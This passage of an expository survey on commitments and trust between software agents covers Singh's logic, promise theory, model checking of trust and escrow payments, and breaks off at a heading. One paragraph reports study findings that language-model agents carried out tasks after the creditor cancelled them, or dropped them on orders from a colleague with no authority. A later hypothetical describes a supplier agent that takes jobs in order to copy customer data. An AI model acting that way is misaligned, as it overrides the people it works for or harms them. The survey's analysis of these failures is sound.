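Singh also lets the debtor cancel a commitment at will, but cancelling may have consequences, which depend on the organisation within which the parties deal. A marketplace may excuse a merchant that cancels and refunds the customer after a tsunami destroys its factory, but may expel one that cancels because somebody else will pay more. Engineers could instead build agents that can't back out, but Singh thinks this would take away the agents' autonomy and leave little reason to model commitments at all.

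Cancelling can also leave the two sides with different records. Suppose Y sends a cancellation just as X sends the payment, and the messages cross. Y records that it withdrew the offer before X accepted, while X records that it accepted by paying and so believes that Y owes it the data unconditionally. Singh calls the two agents misaligned, because the creditor, X, infers a commitment that the debtor, Y, does not. One remedy is to require each agent to notify the other whenever it changes the state of the commitment.

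The creditor can release the debtor or pass the claim on to someone else. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respect the creditor's right to release. In scripted team chats, an agent promised a colleague to do something, such as book a room, once a condition was met, and somebody then cancelled the request. Without instructions about who could cancel, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69 per cent of runs after the creditor had cancelled it directly. The larger gpt-6.1-sol rarely made that mistake, but it dropped the task in 83 per cent of runs when a colleague with no authority over the promise told it to.

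Telling the larger models that a promise belongs to the person who received it (the creditor) made them less likely to obey the wrong person, but telling the smaller models this barely changed how often they carried out cancelled tasks. Those errors fell when the models could see a record of whether the creditor had released the promise. An agent therefore needs to store the state of a commitment as well as the creditor's name.

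Changes to an agreement cause similar trouble. If X and Y move the delivery date, they may forget to say what happens to Y's promise of a refund, which is not yet in force. Wang and colleagues used software to list every outstanding commitment that an amendment had to deal with. On cases chosen to test this problem, the agents ended with the correct obligations 74 per cent of the time with the software and 32 per cent without it.

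### A debt that doesn't depend on anyone's mind

A commitment can exist whatever the debtor intends. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of seating them all. It expects some passengers to miss the flight and will pay compensation if more than 100 turn up.

A commitment doesn't depend on the creditor's beliefs either. In another of Singh's examples, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to stop her from buying one elsewhere. Alessia sees through this and doesn't believe she will get the camera. Bianca is still committed, and Alessia can complain if she pays and nothing arrives. If a commitment were a belief they shared, Alessia's disbelief would release Bianca from it.

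This is useful for agents with different owners, because X can't inspect Y's goals but can read Y's offer. A marketplace settling a dispute can read it too. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023) likewise uses publicly announced commitments in place of intentions that other agents can't see.

Someone can violate a commitment without deserving blame. If a reliable friend promises Singh a lift to the airport but can't provide it because of an emergency, the friend has violated the commitment but has a good excuse. Singh wants to establish whether a violation occurred, from what anyone can observe, before considering motives. Hawley's account of trust also rests on commitments, but it requires the trustor to believe that the commitment exists, whereas Singh's formula for trust includes no beliefs.

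### Trust as a connection between two programs

In *Trust as Dependence*, Singh (2011) accepts Castelfranchi and Falcone's idea that trustors make their plans depend on someone else. Castelfranchi and Falcone look for the plan in the trustor's beliefs and intentions, but Singh points out that a trustor may not have any. The trustor X could be a short script that sends every file to a trustee Y and has no information about Y's skill or willingness, yet the script would still stop working if Y did. Singh therefore treats trust as a connection between two parts of a system, like the assumptions that one piece of software makes about another.

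Singh also wants to separate what trust is from how an agent decides whom to trust. The rules of probability don't determine how likely it is to rain, but they rule out some combinations of estimates, and Singh's rules for T are meant to work the same way. The same rules apply whether X trusts Y because it multiplied four numbers and got 0.73 or because its owner told it to. Other logicians, by contrast, define trust in terms of beliefs. In *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024), for example, an agent that believes one statement, and believes that it supports a second, thereby trusts in the second.

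The disadvantage of T is that it has no degrees or payoffs. T(X, Y, pay, deliver) is either true or false, and X can't tell from it whether paying is worth the risk. Singh suggests that a later version could add degrees by attaching a likelihood to each possible course of events. Until then, X still needs an estimate of Y's reliability and a threshold to compare it with.

For each moment, pair of agents and condition, the model lists the results that the first agent trusts the second to bring about if the condition holds. T(X, Y, pay, deliver) is true if "deliver" is on the list for "pay". The model also marks one course of events as the real one, so a designer can state that what X is counting on will really happen. Almost nothing else follows until the designer adds rules, which Singh calls postulates. Six of them matter most for the purchase.

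| Postulate | What it requires in the purchase |
|---|---|
| Activation | Once X pays, its trust that Y will deliver if paid becomes trust that Y will deliver |
| Completion | Once Y delivers, X no longer trusts Y for that delivery |
| Exposure | If Y is committed to deliver on payment, X trusts it to do so |
| Transient alignment | If X trusts Y to deliver on payment, Y is committed to do so |
| Well-placed trust | If X has paid and trusts Y to deliver, Y really does deliver |
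| Whole-hearted alignment | If X trusts Y and pays, Y stays committed until it delivers, and it does deliver |

T covers only what X is still waiting for Y to do, so it ends when Y delivers, even though a successful delivery would normally make X trust Y more. X's general opinion of Y should be represented separately.

Singh's formula for well-placed trust omits "eventually", so by the paper's own definitions it means that Y has already delivered. Under the Completion postulate, delivery ends the trust, and taken literally, the two postulates would make it impossible for X to trust Y after paying. Singh's explanation makes it clear that delivery may come later, and adding the logic's symbol for "eventually" would fix the formula.

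The last two postulates differ in whether Y must stay committed until it delivers. Suppose X pays, Y cancels, and a fault in Y's software sends X the clean file anyway. X's trust was well placed, because the data arrived, but it was not whole-heartedly aligned, because Y had cancelled. X earns 60 either way, but it would be unwise to rely on another fault for its next order.

### The moment X becomes vulnerable

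The two formulas change together as the purchase goes ahead.

| Step | What Y owes | What X is counting on | X's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y makes its offer and X trusts it | C(Y, X, pay, deliver) | T(X, Y, pay, deliver) | X can still earn 20 alone |
| X pays 40 | C(Y, X, true, deliver) | T(X, Y, true, deliver) | Depends on Y |
| Y delivers | Nothing: discharged | Nothing: completed | 60 |
| Or Y never delivers | Violated | Misplaced trust | −40 |

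"True" in the second row means that no condition remains. X becomes vulnerable at this step, because Y can now keep the money without delivering.

X's possible loss then grows while it waits. If Y backs out immediately and keeps the 40, X still has time to clean the data and ends at minus 20. If X finds out only when it is too late to do the work, it ends at minus 40. The formulas are the same in both cases until Y fails, so an agent that stored only C and T would not notice its position getting worse.

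X becomes vulnerable here at the same time as it activates the commitment only because it has to pay to meet the condition. If Y had offered to deliver on request, with payment due on delivery, X could activate the commitment without risking any money. It would become vulnerable later, when it no longer had time to earn the 20 by itself.

In Singh's sense of "exposure", the debtor Y is exposed when the creditor X is counting on it, because Y can no longer cancel without betraying X's trust. Y therefore risks being accused of letting X down, whereas the risk to X is a loss.

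### Trust without a commitment, and the reverse

Since trust and commitment are independent, there are four possible combinations.

| | Y is committed to deliver | Y is not committed to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **X trusts Y to deliver** | Y owes X what X is counting on | X is counting on something that Y does not owe it |
| **X does not trust Y to deliver** | Y owes X something that X is not counting on | X expects nothing and Y owes nothing |

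The ordinary purchase is in the top left. The bottom right contains most pairs of agents, such as X and a weather service that has never offered to clean data. In the bottom left, X has Y's offer but doubts it, as Alessia doubts Bianca's.

The top right is the most dangerous for X. For example, X's owner mistakenly expected the payment service to hold the 40 until Y delivered, and X trusted the service to do so although it had never offered to. Singh calls this misplaced trust, and adds that the trustee can't be "faulted for noncompliance" if it never made the commitment. An agent fails to comply when it leaves an activated commitment undischarged, and here the service had made no commitment. X can still complain about Y, which owed it the data, but not about the service.

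Singh writes in the same paper that any failure after activation amounts to a betrayal of trust. By Hawley's standard, though, failures in the top right are only disappointments.

A trustee that made no commitment can still be at fault in other ways. If the payment service had advertised "safe payments" to give the impression that it held the money, X's owner could accuse it of deception. The owner might also argue that the advertisement created a commitment by convention. The logic can't settle that dispute, because somebody has to decide which messages create commitments before anyone can apply it.

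### Must every creditor trust its debtor?

The exposure postulate rules out the bottom left of the table, because it implies that every creditor trusts its debtor. This looks false. Suppose Y is committed to deliver if X pays, but X estimates the chance of delivery at 0.2. The postulate still implies that X trusts Y.

One defence, that T isn't a belief, covers only some cases. If X's owner orders it to pay Y and use whatever Y returns, X's work depends on Y even though X expects Y to fail. Singh can call that trust, though it is an unusual use of the word. But if X never intends to pay Y and has already cleaned the data itself, nothing X does depends on Y. Y is still committed until its offer expires, so the commitment exists without trust of any kind.

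The postulate expresses a rule for system designers, that a system should include a commitment only if someone relies on it, so Singh does not need it to be true of all creditors. The later essay accepts that some commitments have no trust behind them. It says that trust in a commitment means the commitment "is not superfluous", so a designer who finds an untrusted one should ask what it is for.

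X might want a commitment that it doesn't trust Y to keep, mainly because a violation would entitle X to a refund. X is then counting on the refund rather than the delivery, so a designer who deleted the untrusted commitment would also remove X's protection. Deleting untrusted commitments is safe only if the designer first checks whether anything else in the system depends on them.

### Repairing John Doe's car

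Singh applies the logic to a real insurer's procedure for car repairs. A driver, John Doe, has an accident and phones Europ Assist, which runs the call centre for the insurer, AGFIL. Europ Assist helps Doe choose a garage and forwards the claim to AGFIL. AGFIL passes it to Lee Consulting Services, which gets estimates from the mechanic and decides whether to honour the claim. If all goes well, the mechanic repairs the car and AGFIL pays.

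The original diagram of the procedure shows which company does what and in what order, but it leaves out Doe, for whom the system exists. Earlier researchers had redescribed the procedure as a set of commitments between the companies. Singh asks the more basic question of who has to trust whom. Doe must trust the mechanic to repair the car, and the mechanic must trust AGFIL to pay for the repair.

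Under the postulates, Doe activates his trust in the mechanic by bringing in the car, and the mechanic completes it by repairing the car. If Doe is also counting on a loan car for a week, he can treat that as a separate expectation. The mechanic's trust in AGFIL should last until the mechanic sends the bill, since a lack of payment before then is no evidence against AGFIL.

Singh recommends designing a system in the same order. The designer first lists the roles, then the trust each role must place in others, and only then looks for commitments to support that trust. A commitment can help in two ways. The mechanic can commit to the repair, which gives Doe a reason to trust the mechanic. Or AGFIL can commit to getting the car repaired if an approved garage fails. Doe may then trust a mechanic he knows nothing about, or need less trust because he has less to lose.

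The same method would have caught the mistake about the payment service. A designer would list everything X needs to count on: that Y will deliver, that Y won't sell the records, and that the service will hold the money. The designer would then look for a commitment behind each and find none behind the third. A designer who started from existing contracts could easily miss this, because there was no contract to look at. But Singh works through the insurance case only on paper, and doesn't test whether designers who start with trust find more gaps than those who start with contracts.

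In *Sociotechnical Trust*, Chopra, Paja and Giorgini (2011) extend the method by letting one trust relationship support another. In their example, Alice pays a laboratory for a medical test. If the laboratory fails to deliver the results, it owes her a refund and a discount coupon. Alternatively, a hospital may commit to delivering the results when the laboratory can't. They count one system as more trustworthy for Alice than another if it has all the other's trust relationships plus one that supports them.

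This makes it possible to compare marketplaces before anyone has used them, but it measures what participants promise rather than what they do. A dishonest laboratory could improve its standing by promising refunds that it never pays. Chopra and colleagues also create a trust relationship whenever they create a commitment, so their model leaves out creditors who doubt the commitment, even though a refund is meant to reassure just such a customer.

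### Promises about one's own behaviour

Promise theory is stricter about what an agent can undertake. Burgess (2026) gives its basic rule in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a program that manages large numbers of computers without a central controller.

Suppose Y passes X's file to a subcontractor, Z. Under this rule, Y can't promise that Z will clean it. Y can promise to deliver the file if Z does its part, and must also tell X that it has accepted Z's help. Singh's logic allows more. In one of its formulas, a seller commits to a buyer to get a shipper to commit to the buyer too, although the shipper must still make that commitment itself. This is closer to ordinary business, where a builder is responsible for getting an electrician to turn up. Promise theory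 gives X a better picture of what Y controls, but that detail can require many promises. Burgess calculates that the number needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries.

Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust in promise theory as an agent X's expectation, between 0 and 1, that another agent Y will keep a promise. X makes a separate estimate for each kind of promise, so it might put 0.9 on Y's delivering the file and 0.5 on Y's keeping the records private. Bergstra and Burgess think there is no single correct way to work out these numbers from Y's record, and that each agent must choose its own.

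This definition easily handles a creditor who doubts the promise. If X assigns a probability of 0.2 to Y keeping its promise, the promise still stands, but X's trust in it is low. Under the definition, people must also specify whose promise they mean. For example, someone who trusts a computer to give the right answer may be relying on the machine or on the company that wrote the software. X's owner likewise has to decide whether it is relying on Y or on a promise by Y's owner about how Y will behave.

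Trust without a commitment is harder to describe in this theory, because trust is always trust in a promise. Bergstra and Burgess allow implicit promises, such as a computer's promise to give correct answers. Burgess goes further and counts door handles as promising to open doors. If so, Y's habit of posting a clean dataset every Friday could also count as a promise, and X would seem to have grounds for complaint if Y stopped. Singh avoids this by using separate formulas for trust and commitment, so X can count on the dataset even though Y doesn't owe it.

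Promise theory better explains why X has to take a risk. Suppose Y promises to deliver if X pays, and X promises to pay if Y delivers. Both promises could stand forever without either party acting. Burgess points out that one party must act unconditionally to start the exchange. In Burgess's example, the supplier goes first and risks not being paid, whereas in the original purchase X goes first by paying 40. In a simple exchange like this, the terms can shift the risk from one party to the other but can't remove it.

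Burgess also concludes that when a promise fails, the agent that received it is responsible. Under this "Downstream Principle", the receiver has the final say over the outcome because it can refuse the offer, find a second supplier or plan for a failure. A receiver let down by its provider therefore "only has its own policy to blame". Burgess treats moral blame as a separate, subjective judgement.

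Burgess's approach is sensible advice for X's owner, because X can't control Y but can decide how much to pay in advance and whether to keep a backup. As a rule for settling disputes, though, it would let Y keep the 40 because X should have known better. Under Singh's logic, the failure is the debtor's, however careless the creditor was. A marketplace deciding whether Y must return the money therefore needs Singh's record of what Y owed.

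## Can a computer check whether trust in another agent is justified?

Singh's formulas record what Y owes X and what X is counting on, but before X pays, it also needs to know whether Y can and will deliver. Several groups of logicians have tried to use a program to determine this. They describe the agents and their surroundings in a formal model, write trust as a formula, and use the program to test whether the formula is true in the model.

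The formulas belong to modal logic, which adds operators such as "X believes that" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, whether a sentence is true depends only on the facts of one situation, but with a modal operator it can depend on other situations too. "X believes that Y's server is running" is true if the server is running in every situation that X considers possible, and "eventually X has clean data" is true if X has it at some later time. Operators can be nested, as in "X believes that Y believes that X has paid". Nesting is useful for describing trust, which often depends on what one agent thinks another believes or intends.

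A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a formula, and works out whether the formula holds in the model. For the purchase, the model might list a few states (offered, paid, delivered, cancelled) and the steps between them. If the formula is "whenever X has paid, Y eventually delivers", the checker examines every route through these states, whereas ordinary testing covers only the runs that somebody thinks to try. If Y can cancel after X pays, the checker finds that route and reports that the formula is false.

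### Four conditions for trusting Y today

Herzig and colleagues turn Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition into a four-part formula for what they call occurrent trust, which is trust that Y will do a particular task here and now. Here, "clean" stands for Y's action and "data" for the statement that X has usable data.

| Part | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pref(X, Eventually data) | X prefers futures in which it gets usable data |
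| Capability | Bel(X, ¬After(Y:clean, false)) | X believes that Y can do the cleaning |
| Power | Bel(X, After(Y:clean, data)) | X believes that the cleaning will give it usable data |
| Intention | Bel(X, Pref(Y, Does(Y:clean))) | X believes that Y intends to clean now |

X has occurrent trust in Y if all four are true. The second formula means that there is at least one way to clean. It is the negation of "false holds after cleaning", where "after" means "after every possible way of carrying out the action". Since "false" can never be true, it could hold after every way of cleaning only if there were no way to clean.

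The third condition is strict. If one run in a thousand might corrupt the file, "data" doesn't hold after every run, and an X that knows this can't trust Y at all. Herzig and colleagues mention a looser version, which only requires the action to make the result more probable. They also point out that power can depend on knowledge, since a thief can't open a safe without knowing its combination. Likewise, Y can't clean an encrypted file if it doesn't know the password, even if its software is excellent.

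Capability and intention together imply that Y will do the job, or at least attempt it, so X can conclude that its data is on the way. However, the formula describes Y only through X's beliefs, so all four conditions can hold even if X has been deceived by forged references. A program that checks this formula can therefore determine only whether X trusts Y. To determine whether Y deserves that trust, it would have to check the last three conditions again without "X believes" in front of them.

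### Trusting Y in general

Dispositional trust, the more general kind, requires only a goal that X might have one day, and X's three beliefs become conditional. X believes that, from now on, Y can clean whenever one condition holds, cleaning produces usable data whenever a second holds, and Y intends to clean whenever a third holds.

| Belief | Formula | A suitable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Bel(X, Henceforth (k₁ → ¬After(Y:clean, false))) | k₁: Y has a file and a working server |
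| Power | Bel(X, Henceforth (k₂ → After(Y:clean, data))) | k₂: it is the right file, and Y's instructions are correct |
| Intention | Bel(X, Henceforth (k₃ → Pref(Y, Does(Y:clean)))) | k₃: Y believes that X has ordered and paid |

The original example, in which a seller posts a product, shows why the first two conditions differ. A seller with the wrong address can still send the parcel, but it won't reach the buyer.

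If X has dispositional trust in Y, has a new dataset, and believes that all three conditions hold, then it also has occurrent trust in Y for that order. Occurrent trust doesn't imply dispositional trust, because X might trust Y with today's file only because it knows that Y has nothing else to do today. Dispositional trust can also fail to carry over to a particular order. If Y has misread a message and thinks X wants the file left alone, X shouldn't count on Y this time, however good its general opinion of Y.

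The third condition is the hardest to specify, because Y could have many reasons to do the work. Herzig and colleagues describe one kind of agent that acts when it believes the trustor wants it to, and another that acts when it believes it is obliged to. Two suppliers with identical records could differ in this motive. If a court declared the contract void, the supplier that acted out of obligation would have no reason to continue.

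### Alice, Bob and forty dollars

These definitions give X no probabilities to compare with a threshold. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) noted in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* that earlier modal versions of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory also didn't consider automatic checking, and they set out to supply both probabilities and a way to check trust automatically. They model the agents as players in a game with elements of chance. Each state includes every agent's goals and current intention. Some steps are physical, such as making a payment, and others are changes of goal or intention. Three operators cover these mental changes.

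| Operator | When a statement about an agent is true |
|---|---|
| Goal | The result holds whichever goals the agent might take up |
| Intention | The result holds whichever intention the agent might actually form |
| Capability | The result holds under at least one intention that the model permits the agent |

Competence trust is the probability of success if the trustee forms the best intention it is permitted to form. Disposition trust is the probability of success if the trustee forms the worst intention it might really form. The permitted intentions may include some that the trustee would never form. The trustor usually can't be sure which state the game is in, so in both cases it averages the probability over the possible states, weighted by its beliefs.

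Huang and colleagues use a running example in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice keeps her money, the game ends. If she invests it with Bob, he can turn their combined 15 dollars into 40, then either split the money evenly or keep it all.

Bob can't see Alice's goals. He starts out thinking there is a 2/3 chance that she is "active", in which case she invests nine times in ten, and a 1/3 chance that she is "passive" and invests three times in ten. When she invests, he updates by Bayes' rule:

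(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7

Bob is either an "opportunist", who always keeps the money, or an "investor", who shares it if he is more than 70 per cent sure that Alice is active. He initially puts that probability at 2/3, which is too low for an investor to share. Alice's decision to invest raises it to 6/7, which is high enough. This is a small formal example of Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim that relying on a trustee can make it more willing.

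Alice, for her part, thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. The model gives her three different numbers.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Competence trust that Bob will share | 1 |
| Disposition trust that Bob will share | 1/2 |
| Belief that Bob will share | 3/8 |

Competence trust is complete because the rules allow Bob to share regardless of his goals. Disposition trust is 1/2 because only an investor will share. Her belief that Bob will share is lower, at 3/8, because she guesses that an investor shares only three times in four, and half of 3/4 is 3/8.

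Alice strangely trusts Bob more than she expects him to share, because Huang and colleagues calculate disposition trust from the intentions Bob would really form, which Alice can't observe, but calculate her belief from her own guesses. They concede that this may be unrealistic and describe an alternative that uses her guesses for both, which would make both 3/8. The alternative is better for Alice's decision. Investing would gain or lose her 10 dollars, so Coleman's rule gives a threshold of 1/2. At 3/8, she would end with 7.50 dollars on average if she invested, so she should keep her 10. The original definition makes more sense for a designer who has written Bob's rules and wants to know how much trust he deserves.

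### Which questions can an algorithm answer?

Huang and colleagues prove that checking formulas in their full logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The difficulty comes from beliefs that depend on an agent's entire history of observations, which can grow without limit. They identify three restricted versions of the logic whose formulas an algorithm can check.

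| Version | What it can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Statements that look a fixed number of steps ahead | At most exponential time; PSPACE-hard |
| Long-run | Statements about one agent's beliefs or trust over an unlimited time | PSPACE-complete |
| Certainty | How likely an agent is to become certain of something that, once true, stays true | Polynomial time |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time needed may grow much faster. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE.

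With the version that needs the least computation, X's owner could find out how likely X is to become certain that Y has delivered, since a delivery can't be undone. The owner couldn't use it to find out whether X's trust in Y will reach 0.6. The long-run version needs several further restrictions, including one on how the agent's beliefs may develop. Neither version covers agents whose intentions depend on their beliefs, which excludes Bob's rule for sharing, but the bounded version covers that rule. The bounded version should also suit a purchase with a deadline, because the checker then needs to look only as far as the deadline. Huang and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for a working checker, which they had not yet built.

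A model can be too large even for a fast algorithm. If ten suppliers each have four possible goals, there are more than a million combinations of goals, and the model must also include the suppliers' actions.

### A good record and a flat battery

A delivery vehicle may have completed every job so far and still fail at the next one because its battery is low. Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, use this example to distinguish typical trust, which is based on an agent's record, from actual trust, which is based on what the agent can do and intends to do in the present state. They would let a trusting agent use records to shortlist suppliers, but not to make the final choice.

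The group's shorter paper, *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (2024), gives a definition that an existing model checker, MCMAS, can test. X has actual trust in Y for a result if, in every state that X can't distinguish from the present one, Y has an action that brings about the result whatever other agents do, and the result is consistent with Y's publicly declared intentions. The trustee can also be a group, and adding a member can destroy trust. For example, X may trust Y alone to edit a file, but not Y together with a subcontractor that has declared it will leave every file unaltered.

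This formula is weaker than the idea it is meant to express. Suppose Y has declared only that it will back up its own servers tonight. That is consistent with cleaning X's file, so Y passes, although it has no plan to clean anything. Y also needs only to have a suitable action available, not to choose it. A successful check shows that Y could deliver and has declared nothing that rules it out, so it tests competence and opportunity much better than willingness. The definition also covers only one step ahead, and the group leaves longer plans to later work.

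*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, an earlier paper by two members of the group, deals with willingness more directly by requiring a commitment. In Event-B, a designer starts with a rough model and adds detail in stages, proving each time that the new version is consistent with the old one. In the first stage, a customer can trust a vehicle with a task if the vehicle is able to do it. The second stage also requires the customer to know that the vehicle is able, and the third requires the vehicle to have committed to doing the task for this customer. The commitment matters because a nearby, fully charged vehicle may be busy delivering someone else's groceries.

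Rodin, a proof tool, automatically proved that recording a new trust relation preserves two properties: no agent trusts itself, and each customer always has at least one vehicle to trust for every task. These proofs are only about the records, so somebody still has to enter which vehicles can do which tasks and keep the entries up to date. If a vehicle's battery runs down and its entry doesn't change, both properties still hold even though the vehicle can't deliver the groceries.

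### Execute, delegate or block

All the logics so far help X decide whether to rely on Y. A company may also want a middle option for an agent it trusts too little to let act alone but too much to exclude. *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni, 2026) adds this option to L-DINF, an existing logic for agents that reason and work in groups.

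The extension has five ordered trust levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. An evaluator assigns a level to each agent. A policy authority, which can be separate from the evaluator, sets thresholds for each action, and two of these determine the outcome.

| Level of trust in the agent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At or above the autonomy threshold | Execute: the agent may act alone |
| Between the two thresholds | Delegate: a more trusted agent should act instead |
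| At or below the blocking threshold | Block: the agent may not act |

Here, an agent has to delegate an action because others don't trust it enough. Castelfranchi and Falcone use "delegate" in almost the opposite sense, in which X delegates to Y because X trusts Y enough.

In Costantini and Pitoni's example, a sensor raises an alert and infers that an attacker has compromised a computer, and the proposed response is to isolate the machine. The evaluator has medium trust in a junior analyst, which meets the medium thresholds for intending the action and for counting as able to do it. But medium trust is below the very high threshold for autonomy and above the low threshold for blocking, so the outcome for the analyst is "delegate".

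The analyst's team trusts a senior responder enough to meet the separate threshold for borrowing someone from another team. The evaluator's trust in the responder is very high, so the responder may act alone. The responder prefers an equivalent but less disruptive measure, and restricts the computer's network access instead of cutting it off. If the authority raised the blocking threshold from low to medium, the logic would block the analyst, even though the analyst's skill and record had not changed.

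The purchase also fits this scheme. If each level covers a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1, X's degree of trust in Y, 0.73, counts as high. Coleman's threshold of 0.6 for the ordinary job becomes high, and the threshold of 0.8 for the urgent job becomes very high. With a low blocking threshold, Y may do the ordinary job but must leave the urgent one to a better supplier. The logic contains no payoffs, so the authority has to work out these thresholds separately. It also treats a supplier at 0.61 the same as one at 0.79, because both count as high.

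The extension is less convincing as an account of what agents intend. It defines an agent as intending an action exactly when the agent can perform the action and the evaluator trusts the agent enough. This implies that a thief whom nobody trusts can't intend to steal, and that a trusted employee who could empty the safe intends to do so. The formula makes sense only as a permission to intend. X needs another way to represent the intentions of suppliers it distrusts, because they are the most likely to cost it money. The logic can also classify an analyst as blocked, but someone has to revoke the analyst's password separately.

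### Is the model right?

A proof in any of these logics establishes that a property holds in every run of the model, including runs with combinations of events that nobody would have thought to test. The proof applies to the real Y only if the model matches Y, and the least certain part of the model is usually its description of Y's mind.

| Logic | What it takes as given | How that could be wrong |
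|---|---|---|
| Herzig and colleagues | X's beliefs about Y's intention | Y forged its references |
| Huang and colleagues | A list of Y's possible goals and intentions | Y has a goal that isn't on the list |
| Akintunde and colleagues | Y's declared intentions | Y lied |
| Costantini and Pitoni | An evaluator's rating of Y | The rating is out of date |

Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's true intentions are hard to determine, especially when people and AI systems work together. Declared intentions are easier to obtain, but relying on them means believing the agent that declared them. X's model may already depend on such trust if X learned about Y's abilities from Y's own announcements. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) offers an algorithm for checking beliefs that rest on trust and change after public announcements, but X must still decide which sources to trust.

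The designer can also check the wrong property. Suppose Y takes on cleaning jobs because they let it copy customer lists. A checker can correctly confirm that Y will complete the jobs. It would report the theft only if the model included copying as a possible action and somebody had written a formula that forbids it.

Language-model agents are even harder to model, because nobody can write a short, complete list of the intentions they might form. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that used model checking to ensure that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its own software checks each message against fixed rules during the negotiation, a more modest task that doesn't require a theory of what the agents intend. The software could stop Y from making an offer that breaks the rules, but X couldn't use it to find out whether Y will keep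 to an offer that follows them.

### Does a proof leave anything to accept?

If X could prove that Y will deliver, X might seem not to need trust. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) distinguishes trust from verification in its rules. Verifying a statement gives an agent reason to trust it, but an agent that trusts a statement can't always verify it. If it always could, trust and verification would be the same thing, and the logic wouldn't need trust. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* also treats trusting a statement as accepting it as true even though it might be false.

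Huang and colleagues prove a related result. If X can observe the whole state of the system, including Y's goals and intentions, every statement about X's trust in Y is equivalent to a statement about what Y could do or will do, without reference to X's beliefs. The outcome can still depend on chance even when X knows everything about Y, for example if Y's server fails on one job in ten.

A proof can change X's estimate of how likely Y is to deliver, but X's vulnerability stays at 60. Suppose a checker proves that Y always delivers in the model, and suppose Y delivers half the time if the model is wrong. If X is 90 per cent sure of the model, its estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it should accept even the urgent job. If X is 50 per cent sure, its estimate is 0.75, and it should accept only the ordinary job.

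X now relies on the people who wrote the model and the checker as well as on Y. This is an improvement if those people know Y well and have nothing to gain from its cheating. If Y's owner supplied the model, X is little better off, because it still depends on what the other side tells it.

A proof could reduce the vulnerability if it were about X's losses instead of Y's intentions. For example, a checker might prove that a payment service always returns the 40 in time if Y fails, so that X never ends below 20 in the model, whatever Y wants. The model would also be much easier to get right, because a payment service with a few fixed rules is simpler to describe than a supplier's mind.

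## When can contracts, monitoring and sanctions replace trust?

If X doubts that Y will deliver, X can look for a better supplier or change the terms so that a failure is less likely or does less harm. Researchers call the second approach control, and it includes penalties, inspections, guarantees and limits on what the supplier can access. They disagree about how control affects trust.

On one view, control substitutes for trust. If a contract punishes Y heavily enough for failing, X doesn't need a good opinion of Y. Luck, Munroe and colleagues (2004), in *Trust and Norms for Interaction*, argue that trust between agents matters less in a society with strict rules and strong enforcement. They add that heavy enforcement among well-meaning agents hinders their dealings and brings little benefit.

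On the other view, trust and control add to each other. The management researchers Das and Teng proposed in 1998 that X's confidence in a transaction is the sum of its trust in its partner Y and its control over Y. Trust is only an expectation about Y's motives, while control is meant to change Y's behaviour. An agent that needs a certain level of confidence can therefore make up for low trust with more control.

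Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, accept part of each view. They agree that control is opposed to strict trust, meaning X's trust in Y's own willingness and competence. But X needs a broader kind of trust before it relies on Y, and a guarantee can supply what strict trust lacks. X must then also trust the guarantee and whoever runs it.

### Paying through an escrow agent

Suppose X hands its 40 to an escrow agent, a third party that holds the money until the job is done. The agent charges X a fee of 5, and passes the 40 to Y if Y delivers or returns it to X if Y fails. X ends with 55 if Y delivers and minus 5 if Y fails. Compared with the 20 it could earn alone, X stands to gain 35 or lose 25, so Coleman's rule gives a threshold of 25/60, or about 0.42.

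| How X pays | Y delivers | Y fails | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, in advance | 60 | −40 | 0.60 |
| Through an honest escrow agent | 55 | −5 | 0.42 |
| Through an escrow agent that keeps the money in one failure out of ten | 55 | −9 on average | 0.45 |

If Y violates its agreement, escrow reduces X's loss from 60 to 25, but another 40 now depends on the escrow agent. If both break their agreements, X ends at minus 45, which is worse than if it had not used escrow. X would then have a complaint against Y about the data and a separate one against the escrow agent about the refund. Y is also vulnerable to the escrow agent, which could keep the 40 after Y delivers the data and leave Y unpaid.

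Even a fairly unreliable escrow agent lowers the threshold, because X needs the refund only when Y fails. The threshold returns to 0.60 only if the agent keeps the money in about 69 per cent of the cases where Y fails.

The fee gives X a reason to stop using escrow once it trusts Y enough. At p = 0.73, an honest escrow agent raises X's average result from 33 to about 39, but at p = 0.95 it lowers the result from 55 to 52. The two options are equal at p = 0.875, and above that X does better by paying Y directly.

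Escrow hardly helps with the urgent job, where a missed deadline costs X another 100. A refund of 40 doesn't cover that loss, so the threshold falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, and X should still refuse if it estimates Y's chance of delivering at 0.73. Escrow also requires somebody to decide whether Y has delivered. An escrow agent that checks only whether a file arrived will release the money even if the file was badly cleaned.

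### When control changes the supplier

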